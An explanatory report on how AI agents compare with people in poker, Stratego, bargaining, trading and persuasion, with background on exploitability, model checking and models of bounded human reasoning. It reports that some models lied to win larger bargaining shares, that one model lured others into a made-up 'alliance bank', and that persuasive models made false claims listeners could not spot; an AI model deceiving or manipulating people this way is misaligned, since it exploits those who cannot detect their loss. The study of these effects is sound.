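# Artificial agents that outplay people in strategic interaction, and what formal verification can guarantee

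## Strategic competence, bounded rationality and verification

In a strategic interaction, or game, each party's result depends on the choices of the others as well as its own. Chess, poker, auctions, salary negotiations and sales calls are all games in this sense. Software agents now take part in many such games. Some of these agents learn by adjusting their behaviour towards whatever has brought them better results in the past, and in some settings they already do better than the people they face. Game theory studies what each party can secure in a game, and behavioural economics studies how people actually choose. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. All three fields bear on the question of which promises to the weaker party hold however capable the other side becomes.

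### The concern

An agent that learns from many encounters may become better at predicting and responding to people than they are at predicting and responding to it. It can profit from this without cheating. For example, a negotiating program that has learned roughly where buyers give up can hold its price just below that point in every conversation. Each buyer agrees freely and no step breaks a law or platform rule, but together the buyers pay more than they would have paid a human seller. Influence can also be hard to notice. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) develops a model in which one party changes what another chooses just by steering attention towards some features of the options, without changing the other's beliefs or values.

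Years before language models could bargain, the behavioural economist Camerer wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (2019) that the technology firms use "can both overcome and exploit human limits". Camerer's example of help is the recommender system, which makes up for a viewer's limited attention and memory by finding films the viewer would have missed. The example of harm is personalised pricing, where a firm uses the same skill at inference to estimate the most each customer would pay and can then charge close to that amount. Camerer expected personalised prices to hurt habitual customers and help savvy ones, who would learn to look like people unwilling to pay much.

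March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, took up this remark and added the worry that people, who tend to underestimate how rational others are, might make the same mistake about machines. Yet people did fairly well in the 90 experiments with computer players that March reviewed. They often learned to exploit the programs, even some that adapted to them, though sophisticated algorithms outperformed people in certain environments, including trading markets. Most of the experimenters used computer players to gain control over an experiment rather than to build a strong opponent, so the review is weak evidence about agents trained to win.

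More recent writers worry about agents that act for people as well as against them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that a capability gap could directly worsen the weaker party's result in a negotiation. They add that corporate agents could use familiar manipulative practices, such as scarcity cues and hidden information, at a scale and speed no human sales staff could match. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points to early evidence of predictable losses for the less capable agent. Both works also suggest that widely available consumer agents could counter this by comparing prices, flagging deceptive ones and negotiating for their users, and could loosen online platforms' hold over those users.

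Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates such a loss in a small market where versions of the company's AI model, Claude, traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of the four runs, a coin toss decided whether a person got a stronger or a weaker version. The stronger version sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. This advantage did not require anyone to break a rule. Participants rated the fairness of the two versions' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides, which suggests that the losing side may not notice its loss. The participants were volunteers from one office, and a machine bargained on each side, so the figures do not measure a gap between agents and people.

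An agent does not need general intelligence to outplay people at one game. A trading program can beat human traders in one market format and be useless in any other, but people who trade in that format still lose to it.

Outperforming someone is also different from harming them. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, but in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. In Anthropic's market, for example, the weaker model sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and the stronger model sold it for $65. Suppose the owner would have accepted $20. Either sale then leaves the owner better off than no sale, by $18 or by $45, so the weaker model did harm only if its result is compared with the stronger model's sale. The owner can avoid being made worse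 off by a sale by refusing any price below $20, but it is much harder to guarantee the owner a decent share of the gains.

### Games, strategies and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Two players choose at the same moment; rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A strategy is a rule that determines what a player does in every situation it may meet, and it may leave some of the choice to chance. Suppose a person plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with no other pattern. An opponent who knows these habits can compare three simple replies.

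| Opponent always plays | Wins against | Loses against | Opponent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Rock (40%) | Scissors (30%) | +0.1 |
| Rock | Scissors (30%) | Paper (30%) | 0 |
| Scissors | Paper (30%) | Rock (40%) | −0.1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. Here the best response is to play paper every time, which makes the person lose 0.1 a round.

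In general, let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the person's play. The opponent averages r − s by always playing paper, s − p by always playing rock, and p − r by always playing scissors. These averages add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent has a profitable reply. All three are zero only when r, p and s are each one third, so uniform play is the only mixture that loses nothing on average to any opponent.

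The maximin value is the most a player can secure on average whatever the others do, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average payoff against its worst opponent falls below the maximin value. It is 0.1 for the person in the example and 0 for uniform play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two uniform players are in equilibrium. The biased person and the constant paper player are not, because the person could switch to scissors and win every round. Exploiting the person's bias therefore makes an opponent exploitable too, while uniform play avoids this risk but earns nothing from the bias.

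An average loss of 0.1 per round is hard to notice. After 25 rounds the expected loss is 2.5, while chance typically moves the total by about 4 in either direction. After 300 rounds the expected loss is 30 and the typical swing is about 14, so an opponent who keeps playing that long can be fairly confident of making a profit.

People's choices follow patterns that a fixed mixture of moves does not capture. They favour rock on the first move, and, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) recounts, they tend to repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost. An opponent who spots such a pattern can exploit it even if the player uses all three moves equally often. For example, someone who plays rock, paper, scissors in strict rotation can lose every round. Current language models are good at finding such patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and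 LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models won more often than people against the same set of predictable programs.

The protection that uniform play gives is specific to two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value whatever the other player does. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who follows one convention has no protection from a driver who follows the other.

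### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality partly explains why people do not simply adopt uniform play, even though it is safe. Herbert Simon, an American economist and early AI researcher, introduced the idea in the 1950s when he proposed to study choice under limits of memory, time, attention, information and computing power. As *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) summarises it, a person with such limits sets an aspiration level, a standard of what would be good enough, and takes the first option that meets it instead of searching for the best one. Simon called this satisficing. A buyer who wants a used car for under $8,000 and takes the first sound one at $7,900 is satisficing, and a seller who can guess the $8,000 limit can exploit it. Simon also distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns whether a choice suits the person's goals in the circumstances,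 from procedural rationality, which concerns whether the person deliberated sensibly, given the time and effort it takes. The car buyer may have been procedurally rational.

Machines also have limits on their reasoning. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) treats departures from ideal play as the gap between what an unlimited reasoner would compute and what a limited one produces. A language model is limited by its computing budget and the length of text it can take into account, so Teo expects its errors to have a different structure from human ones. No actual agent, therefore, plays perfectly. This helps the weaker party, because exploitability is measured against the worst possible opponent, so a bound on it also covers every weaker opponent, including agents that nobody has built yet.

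### Model checking

Testing a program means running it many times and looking for faults, whereas model checking automatically checks every possible run of a mathematical model. The model consists of a finite set of states, one or more starting states, the possible moves between states, and labels that record which basic facts are true in each state. The designer also writes a specification, which states precisely what the system must always, never or eventually do. Specifications are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, the version that Hyland uses most, G stands for "always", F for "eventually", U for "until" and X for "in the next state". The algorithm either confirms that every run of the model satisfies the specification or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it.

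Suppose a website runs rock-paper-scissors for money. The person and the opponent start with 10 each and bet 1 per round, and the site ends the game when the person's balance falls to 5 or reaches 20. The model can use this balance as its state, which gives 16 states, from 5 to 20. From any balance between 6 and 19, the next round can lower it by 1, leave it unchanged or raise it by 1. The states 5 and 20 lead only to themselves. The specification G(balance ≥ 5) means that the balance never drops below 5. The algorithm marks every state reachable from 10, finds none below 5, and reports that the specification holds.

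If the players can double the stake whenever they like, the check fails. The counterexample is the run 10, 8, 6, 4, in which the person loses three doubled rounds in a row, and it shows the designer what to repair.

The specification F(game over) fails even at the original stake, because the model allows an endless series of ties. Such a series has probability zero against the biased person of the earlier example, but ordinary model checking covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. A designer who also wants the stake to stay at 1 until the person agrees to raise it might write this with U. In linear temporal logic, "until" also requires that the person eventually agrees, so a cautious person who never does would make the specification false. Hyland counts this difficulty of stating what "correct" means as one of the two main obstacles to the method. The other is the explosion in the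 number of states. If the model has to remember the last ten rounds, each with nine combinations of moves, the 16 balances become as many as 56 billion states.

G(balance ≥ 5) holds for every strategy on either side, whether the opponent is a beginner or the best learning agent in existence, because the model allows every move that the rules allow. For the same reason, the guarantee is weak. If both players choose uniformly, the person hits the floor of 5 before reaching 20 with probability two thirds. If the person has the 40-30-30 habit and the opponent always plays paper, the probability is about 96%. The specification doesn't limit how often people reach the floor, which depends on the opponent's skill. To prove anything stronger, the designer has to make an assumption about how the players choose, such as the assumption behind equilibrium checking that all of them are rational.

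Anyone who relies on a guarantee about such an encounter therefore needs to know what is guaranteed, to whom, and under which assumptions about each side. Uniform play guarantees an average loss of zero against an opponent of any skill, provided the player can really randomise, with a die if necessary, and the opponent cannot see the move in advance. The site's floor guarantees a balance of at least 5 to anyone who deposits 10, whatever the skill of either player, but only if the site's software behaves as the model does.

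## How artificial agents now compare with people in games, bargaining and persuasion

How much people need guarantees of this kind depends on how far agents already outperform them. Researchers measure this in several ways, and the results are easy to mix up. In a direct contest, a person and an agent play each other. In a separate comparison, people and agents do the same task apart, for example against the same set of opponents, and researchers compare their scores. In a contest between delegates, machines bargain for the people on both sides, and the result shows what a person loses by having the weaker machine. Only a direct contest measures what an agent takes from a person who faces it. A lead in a separate comparison may not carry over to a direct contest, because a player who beats predictable opponents faster than anyone else may still do badly against an unpredictable one.

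### Poker and war games

In 2017 the program Libratus outplayed champion poker players in two-player matches, partly through oversized bets that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), top players did not use at the time. A current benchmark is GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a strong professional wins about 5 of them per 100 hands. The comparison with people is indirect, because the company tested its program against other programs; matches with top professionals take weeks and are expensive.

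General-purpose language models still lose to the poker program GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against it without tools and adjusted the results for luck. GPT-5.3, the best of them, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-4, less than three years older, lost 136. A player who never bets and folds whenever possible loses about 65. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave newer models detailed written poker rules, and GPT-5.5 lost only 5.7 with them. Both tests measure models against a program, so they do not show how the models would do against people.

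Losses to GTO Wizard AI also understate how much a language model could lose. That program plays a fixed strategy whoever its opponent is, so it gains nothing from some kinds of habit, just as uniform play in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing from a person who favours rock. Provost and colleagues saw that GPT-5.3, when facing an opening raise, re-raised only with its very best hands. An observant opponent could fold most hands whenever the model re-raised. The amount a player loses to one opponent is therefore only a minimum for its exploitability, whether the player is a person or a model.

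Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that the program DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform with an 84% win rate. The best people were still ahead then, but a program called Ataraxos has since overtaken them. Ataraxos, described by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

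The terms of this match favoured the human player. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for every win and draw. Because he had time and a reason to look for a weakness, the result is better evidence of low exploitability than a quick match would be. However, one person's search over 20 games does not prove a bound on exploitability. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played 40 more games against Ataraxos and won 2. A version for Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with more bluffing, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

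*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained only by playing itself, for seven days on four graphics processors. It led all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26% and 36% of their games, so "superhuman" here means a clear edge over many games, without certainty of winning any single one.

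Diplomacy is a war game in which seven players negotiate and form and break alliances. Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022. *DipLLM* (2025) still treated Cicero as the state of the art, though its own comparisons between programs used games without negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had general-purpose models play the full game, with negotiation, against copies of a small open model. Larger models scored higher on average, but between 6% and 14% of the orders were invalid. Programs filled every seat in both sets of games, so neither paper shows how well a current model would play against people who negotiate with it.

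### Reading an opponent's habits

The poker, Stratego and Generals.io programs each learned one game. Customers and employees are more likely to meet a general-purpose language model, and Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of how such models and people read an opponent. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. They gave four language models nearly the same instructions and had each model play 20 games against every program. Some programs had a fixed rule for choosing a move based on the last few moves, and followed it 90% of the time. The others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them.

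Both people and models won far more than the third of rounds expected by chance against programs that followed simpler fixed rules. Neither did so against the most complex program. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 did better than people against two programs just below that level of complexity, where people won at close to the chance rate. These three models also found the patterns sooner, which explains part of their lead, because people who did find a pattern ended up winning at a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, did no better than people against the hard programs, and it won less as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long record of past rounds.

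To look for the source of these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to raise a score. Here the score favored simple programs that predicted a player's next move well. The resulting programs for people and for the three stronger models all keep a table of how well each move has worked after each combination of previous moves. They also all keep a record of the opponent's habits, which they use to forecast the opponent's next move. In the program for people, this record holds three numbers, the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors. It holds nine for the two Gemini models, because it counts each move separately after each previous move, and 27 for GPT 5.1.

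The size of the record matters against the previous section's player, who goes through rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. This player uses all three moves equally often, so their frequencies don't help predict the next move. A table of nine numbers soon shows that paper always follows rock. The human program can still learn to beat the rotation through its table of payoffs, but this takes more trial and error, which would fit the finding that people learned to beat it later.

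The extracted programs are hypotheses that predict the data well, but they describe an average person, and a skilled player may well keep a more detailed record. Most importantly, no person played a model, and human play is less regular than a rule that holds 90% of the time, so the win rates do not show how many rounds a model would win against a person. None of the extracted programs allows for an opponent who is modelling it in return, which leaves both the models and the people vulnerable to a player who does.

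Predicting people may also take a different skill from predicting simple programs. In the game "guess the number", each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. Most people stop after a step or two, which models of limited reasoning try to explain. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alekseenko and three colleagues gave classic versions of this game to five language models, 50 times each. In the two-thirds version, people had averaged 36.73, whereas the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24.

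The lowest guesses, which look the most rational, would lose in a crowd of people. People guess 36.73 on average, and two thirds of that is about 24.5. A guess of 2.80 misses this target by 21.7, while a person who guesses the human average misses it by 12.2. A model that guesses this low plays as if people were more rational than they are and had all reasoned almost to the end. Other models barely make this error. The one with the highest average guess, 22.24, would miss by only 2.2.

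Alekseenko and colleagues did not have the models play against people, and they paid no prizes. No model correctly explained the easy argument that a guess of 0 cannot lose with only two players, because the lower number always wins. Older models made the opposite mistake in the three-player version. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both answered 50, which doesn't account for how the others might reason. The error changed direction within a few generations of models, so people can hardly count on it for protection.

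### Bargaining between people and models

In bargaining, both sides usually gain from a deal, so researchers measure how they divide the gain. If a seller would accept as little as $20 and a buyer would pay up to $70, a deal creates $50 of value. A price of $40 gives the seller $20 of that value (40%) and the buyer $30 (60%).

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school bargained in writing with GPT-5 for up to six rounds. In the first exercise, a property sale in which only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gains from the deal across 68 sessions, and the students took 39.7%. GPT-5 had the advantage both on its own and with added software that made it track the other side's interests and plan each round.

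This is strong evidence about trained negotiators, but some of the difference may come from the roles, because the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. A buyer with convincing alternatives may find it easier to hold out than a seller. Swapping the roles in half the sessions would have separated the effect of the role from the effect of the negotiator.

In the second exercise, a job offer with several terms to settle, the researchers did assign the roles at random. The students took 53.8% of the pie and GPT-5, with the added software, took 46.2%. Chance could easily produce this difference in 40 sessions, so the result is not evidence that either side did better, but it does not rule out a modest gap. The students had just received coaching in this type of negotiation, which may have closed a gap that would otherwise have appeared, but the study had no uncoached group for comparison.

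When only the price is open, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, but with several terms the two sides can increase the deal's total value by trading concessions. For example, a candidate who cares most about location can accept a lower salary in exchange for the preferred location from an employer who cares most about cost. Zhu, Cui and colleagues measured this ability in a separate comparison, using a similar job exercise. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum total value, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%. A good machine negotiator may therefore find deals that leave its human counterpart with more than another person would have offered, even if it keeps the larger share.

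Honesty also differed between models. In contests among the models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. Lies were often more common in bargaining over a single price, where the other side can check few of the claims about costs or rival quotes. The researchers used language models to identify lies and checked their judgements against human ones.

### Trading in groups

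*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models in a trading game that neither had seen before. Each of three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both can gain if the first gives the second blue chips in exchange for green ones. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all, and cannot chat.

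In the study, 216 people played the game, and language models then played it from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both. A program written for the game, which updated its estimate of the other players' values after every response, achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions.

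People and GPT-4o reached similar totals by trading differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more than they asked for, up to five chips for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. Every group contained only one kind of player, so people never played against models. A person trading with two such models might well have come out ahead. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit this tendency in models used to negotiate.

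In a later experiment with a newer model, *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that groups made up entirely of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents achieved more of the possible gain than groups of people (59.5% against 53.7%). They then recruited 243 people to play three games each. In one of these games, every player could hand any turn over to the model without the others seeing who had done so.

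In games where people could delegate to the model, players who never let it make a proposal each gained 21.8% of the group's possible total, compared with 20.1% for those who did use it and 17.9% for players in the earlier all-human games. The model seems to have proposed better trades that also benefited the other side, rather than exploiting the people who kept playing for themselves. The increase over the all-human games was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and people chose whether to delegate, so the better bargainers may have been the ones who kept control. Still, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that a more capable agent must gain at the expense of the people it deals with.

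### Bargaining between delegates

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the office market described in the previous section, models traded with each other rather than with people, and the employees they represented could not intervene. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the run that led to real exchanges, which used only Opus, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison of the models rests mainly on the two runs that mixed them. Opus got better prices than the weaker model as both seller and buyer, and completed about two more deals per person. These estimates are statistically significant, but the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at picking promising trades. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices once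 the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices set by participants who gave that instruction.

Participants' satisfaction ratings and rankings, like their near-identical fairness ratings, suggest that the losing side did not notice. Satisfaction with the two models' deals differed by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. After trading, participants saw the results of all four runs side by side and ranked them without knowing which run was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that chance alone could produce.

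A test with only 28 people can easily miss a real preference, so this one shows only that people had trouble seeing the loss, not that they could not see it at all. This may be because a seller cannot tell from the deal itself that a better agent would have got more. Even someone who sees several sets of results has to compare different bundles of goods, and can easily miss a difference of two or three dollars per item. People who design protections therefore cannot rely on user complaints to reveal such losses.

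### Persuasion

Persuasion is a strategic interaction too, since the persuader chooses what to say and the listener decides what to believe or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a language model, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

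Human and artificial persuaders spoke to separate listeners and never argued against each other. The experiments therefore compare them indirectly, although each conversation with a model was a direct encounter between a machine and the person it was trying to influence. The table gives the shift that each group of human persuaders achieved relative to the control chat, and the further shift that the models achieved.

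| Human persuaders | Number | Shift by people (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, for one of these coached debaters, which was still 4 points below the models' average.

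The models' advantage came largely from volume. They answered within a second and wrote 294 words per message on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very closely. A platform could impose a similar limit, but a model would still be as persuasive as a very good human persuader and shift listeners by nearly 10 points.

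The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were bad at telling accurate claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with the listener's sense that the partner had lied (0.05). As in the office market, the people affected had little chance of noticing a problem from the conversation itself.

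The fourth experiment measured small donations of real money instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade listeners to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect of a single conversation on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The experiments did not test the effect of many conversations with the same system.

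Other conditions may also have favoured the models. Debaters and canvassers are used to speaking but had to type. The website blocked pasting, which stopped people from using prepared answers. Listeners were paid volunteers who did not know their partners, so a persuader they already trusted might have done better than either the models or the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

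### A game of betrayal that people win

People did much better than language models at So Long Sucker, a board game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950 so that a player has to betray an ally to win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* covers 605 games played on a public website in early 2026, each with one person against three language models. People won 88.4% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash had won 70% of the longest games against other models, often by getting them to hand over chips to an invented "alliance bank", but it won only 3.7% against people.

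Poor cooperation among the machines explains the result at least as well as the website's explanation, which is that machine deception failed. When a model captured a pile of chips, it targeted another model 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it had chosen at random among its three opponents. The person could often wait while the models weakened each other. The game is therefore a poor guide to how people would fare against a single agent, or against several agents that one company coordinates.

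The evidence has other weaknesses. The models were mostly small or built for speed, the players chose to take part, and only about a tenth of the sessions were finished. According to the website, losing was not why people quit, since the models had knocked out the human player in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But in 98% of those games nobody had been knocked out yet, so it is hard to say who was ahead. If everyone who played at least one turn and then left had gone on to lose, the human win rate would drop to 15%. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the win rate depends on the unfinished games. The website's figures are also inconsistent. It counts 698 games in total, but describes 146 between models and 605 with people, which add up to 751. The result gives good reason to doubt that success at deceiving other models carries over to people, but it shows little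 else.

### Where the gap is established, absent or unmeasured

The evidence that artificial agents outperform people is strongest in two-player games with fixed rules and hidden information, where some of the world's best players have lost long matches against them. The evidence is also strong for persuading strangers in a single typed conversation. In bargaining over a price, one direct contest suggests that the model has a substantial advantage, but only when it plays the buyer.

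The one direct contest in bargaining over several terms at once found no difference between GPT-5 and students who had just been coached. In the trading game, people who dealt with a capable model did no worse than people who dealt only with each other. People did better than the models in the betrayal game, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies with stronger ones, so these results give little assurance that people will keep up.

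None of the studies covers negotiation by voice, repeated dealings with an agent that remembers the person, or a purchase in which someone spends a large sum of their own money. Nor does any of them measure how exploitable people are, because that depends on how they would do against the worst possible opponent. The agents in the recent direct contests were either general-purpose models or had learned by playing against themselves, and none had been trained to exploit the weaknesses of human opponents. Apart from luck, the losses in the zero-sum games are therefore minimum estimates of how exploitable people are. In Stratego, counting a draw as half a win, an evenly matched player would take half the points. Niemeijer took 15%, about 35 percentage points less than perfect play would secure, against a program that did not try to learn his habits.

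## Mathematical models of limited human reasoning

Match results show how people fared, but a proof about the next match requires a rule that gives the probability of each choice a person might make. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several such rules. Most calculate these probabilities from the game's payoffs and a few numbers fitted to past choices.

### Quantal response

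People seldom pick the worse of two phone contracts when it costs $200 more, but they may well do so when it costs $2 more. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, call such mistakes cost-proportional errors. Quantal response captures them by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × payoff):

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / [exp(λ·u(a)) + exp(λ·u(b)) + …]

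Here u(a) is the average payoff of action a, given how the other players choose, and the sum is over all available actions. The rationality parameter λ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions have average payoffs of 3 and 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 0.5 and 88% at λ = 1. As λ goes to infinity, quantal response approaches best response.

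Only differences between payoffs matter, so payoffs of 103 and 101 give the same percentages as payoffs of 3 and 1. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every payoff by 100, so the modeller has to divide λ by 100 to keep the same prediction.

In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this noisy way to the equally noisy play of the others. Consider a game in which a hider puts a token in a red or a blue box and a guesser names a box. The guesser wins 4 for finding the token in the red box and 1 for finding it in the blue box. The hider wins 1 whenever the guess is wrong. In the Nash equilibrium the guesser names red exactly half the time, however large the red prize is, because any other mixture would make one box safer for the hider. Noisy players behave differently:

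| λ | Guesser names red | Hider uses red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| No limit (Nash) | 50% | 20% |

At moderate values of λ the guesser leans towards the bigger prize, as one might expect of a person.

Quantal response can give different predictions for the same choice, depending on how the modeller lists the options. If the modeller lists the worse of the two phone contracts twice, under two names, the predicted chance of choosing the better one at λ = 0.5 drops from 73% to 58%. The equilibrium version also assumes that each player correctly anticipates everyone else's mistakes. That takes unlimited reasoning about other people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the players are limited.

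### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Level-k models limit how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and so on. In "guess two thirds of the average", the game from the previous section, level 0 averages 50, level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2, level 3 guesses 14.8 and level 4 guesses 9.9.

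Researchers need the individual guesses to tell how many steps ahead people reason, because different mixes of players can produce similar averages. The human average of 36.73 is close to level 1, where players reason one step ahead, but a group made up half of random guessers and half of level-2 players would average 36.1.

A level-2 player in this model believes, implausibly, that everyone else is at level 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2004, each player instead responds to the actual mix of players at all lower levels. The model's usual form spreads people over the levels by a Poisson distribution with one parameter, τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the population. At τ = 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so this player expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2.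 The average guess across the whole population is about 33.5 at τ = 1.5 and about 40.5 at τ = 0.73, and the human average lies between these.

Both models depend heavily on what level-0 players do. If these players choose each rock-paper-scissors move with equal probability, every reply earns zero on average. A level-1 player then has no reason to prefer any move and, by assumption, also mixes evenly, as do players at every higher level. Level-k therefore predicts equilibrium play from everyone, but people are known to favour rock and to repeat winning moves.

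Level-k also models mistakes crudely. A common version gives each level a fixed chance of error and spreads the errors evenly over all the wrong actions, regardless of how much each one lowers the player's payoff. In 1994 the economists Stahl and Wilson combined level-k with quantal response in a model now called quantal level-k. Its level-1 and level-2 players respond quantally, each level with its own λ, and level-2 players may be wrong about how reliable level-1 players are. The model has five parameters, two for the shares of the levels and three for reliability.

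### Prospect theory

The models so far assume that people care about average payoffs. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed from experiments on risky choices, drops this assumption. People in the theory measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have or expected to get. With the usual parameter values, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25·x^0.88. The theory also replaces each probability p by a decision weight:

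w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The usual values of γ are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance of a gain carries a weight of 13%, and a 95% chance carries a weight of 79%. A person who fits this model would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $100 unless it could also win them at least about $274. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would accept any win above $100.

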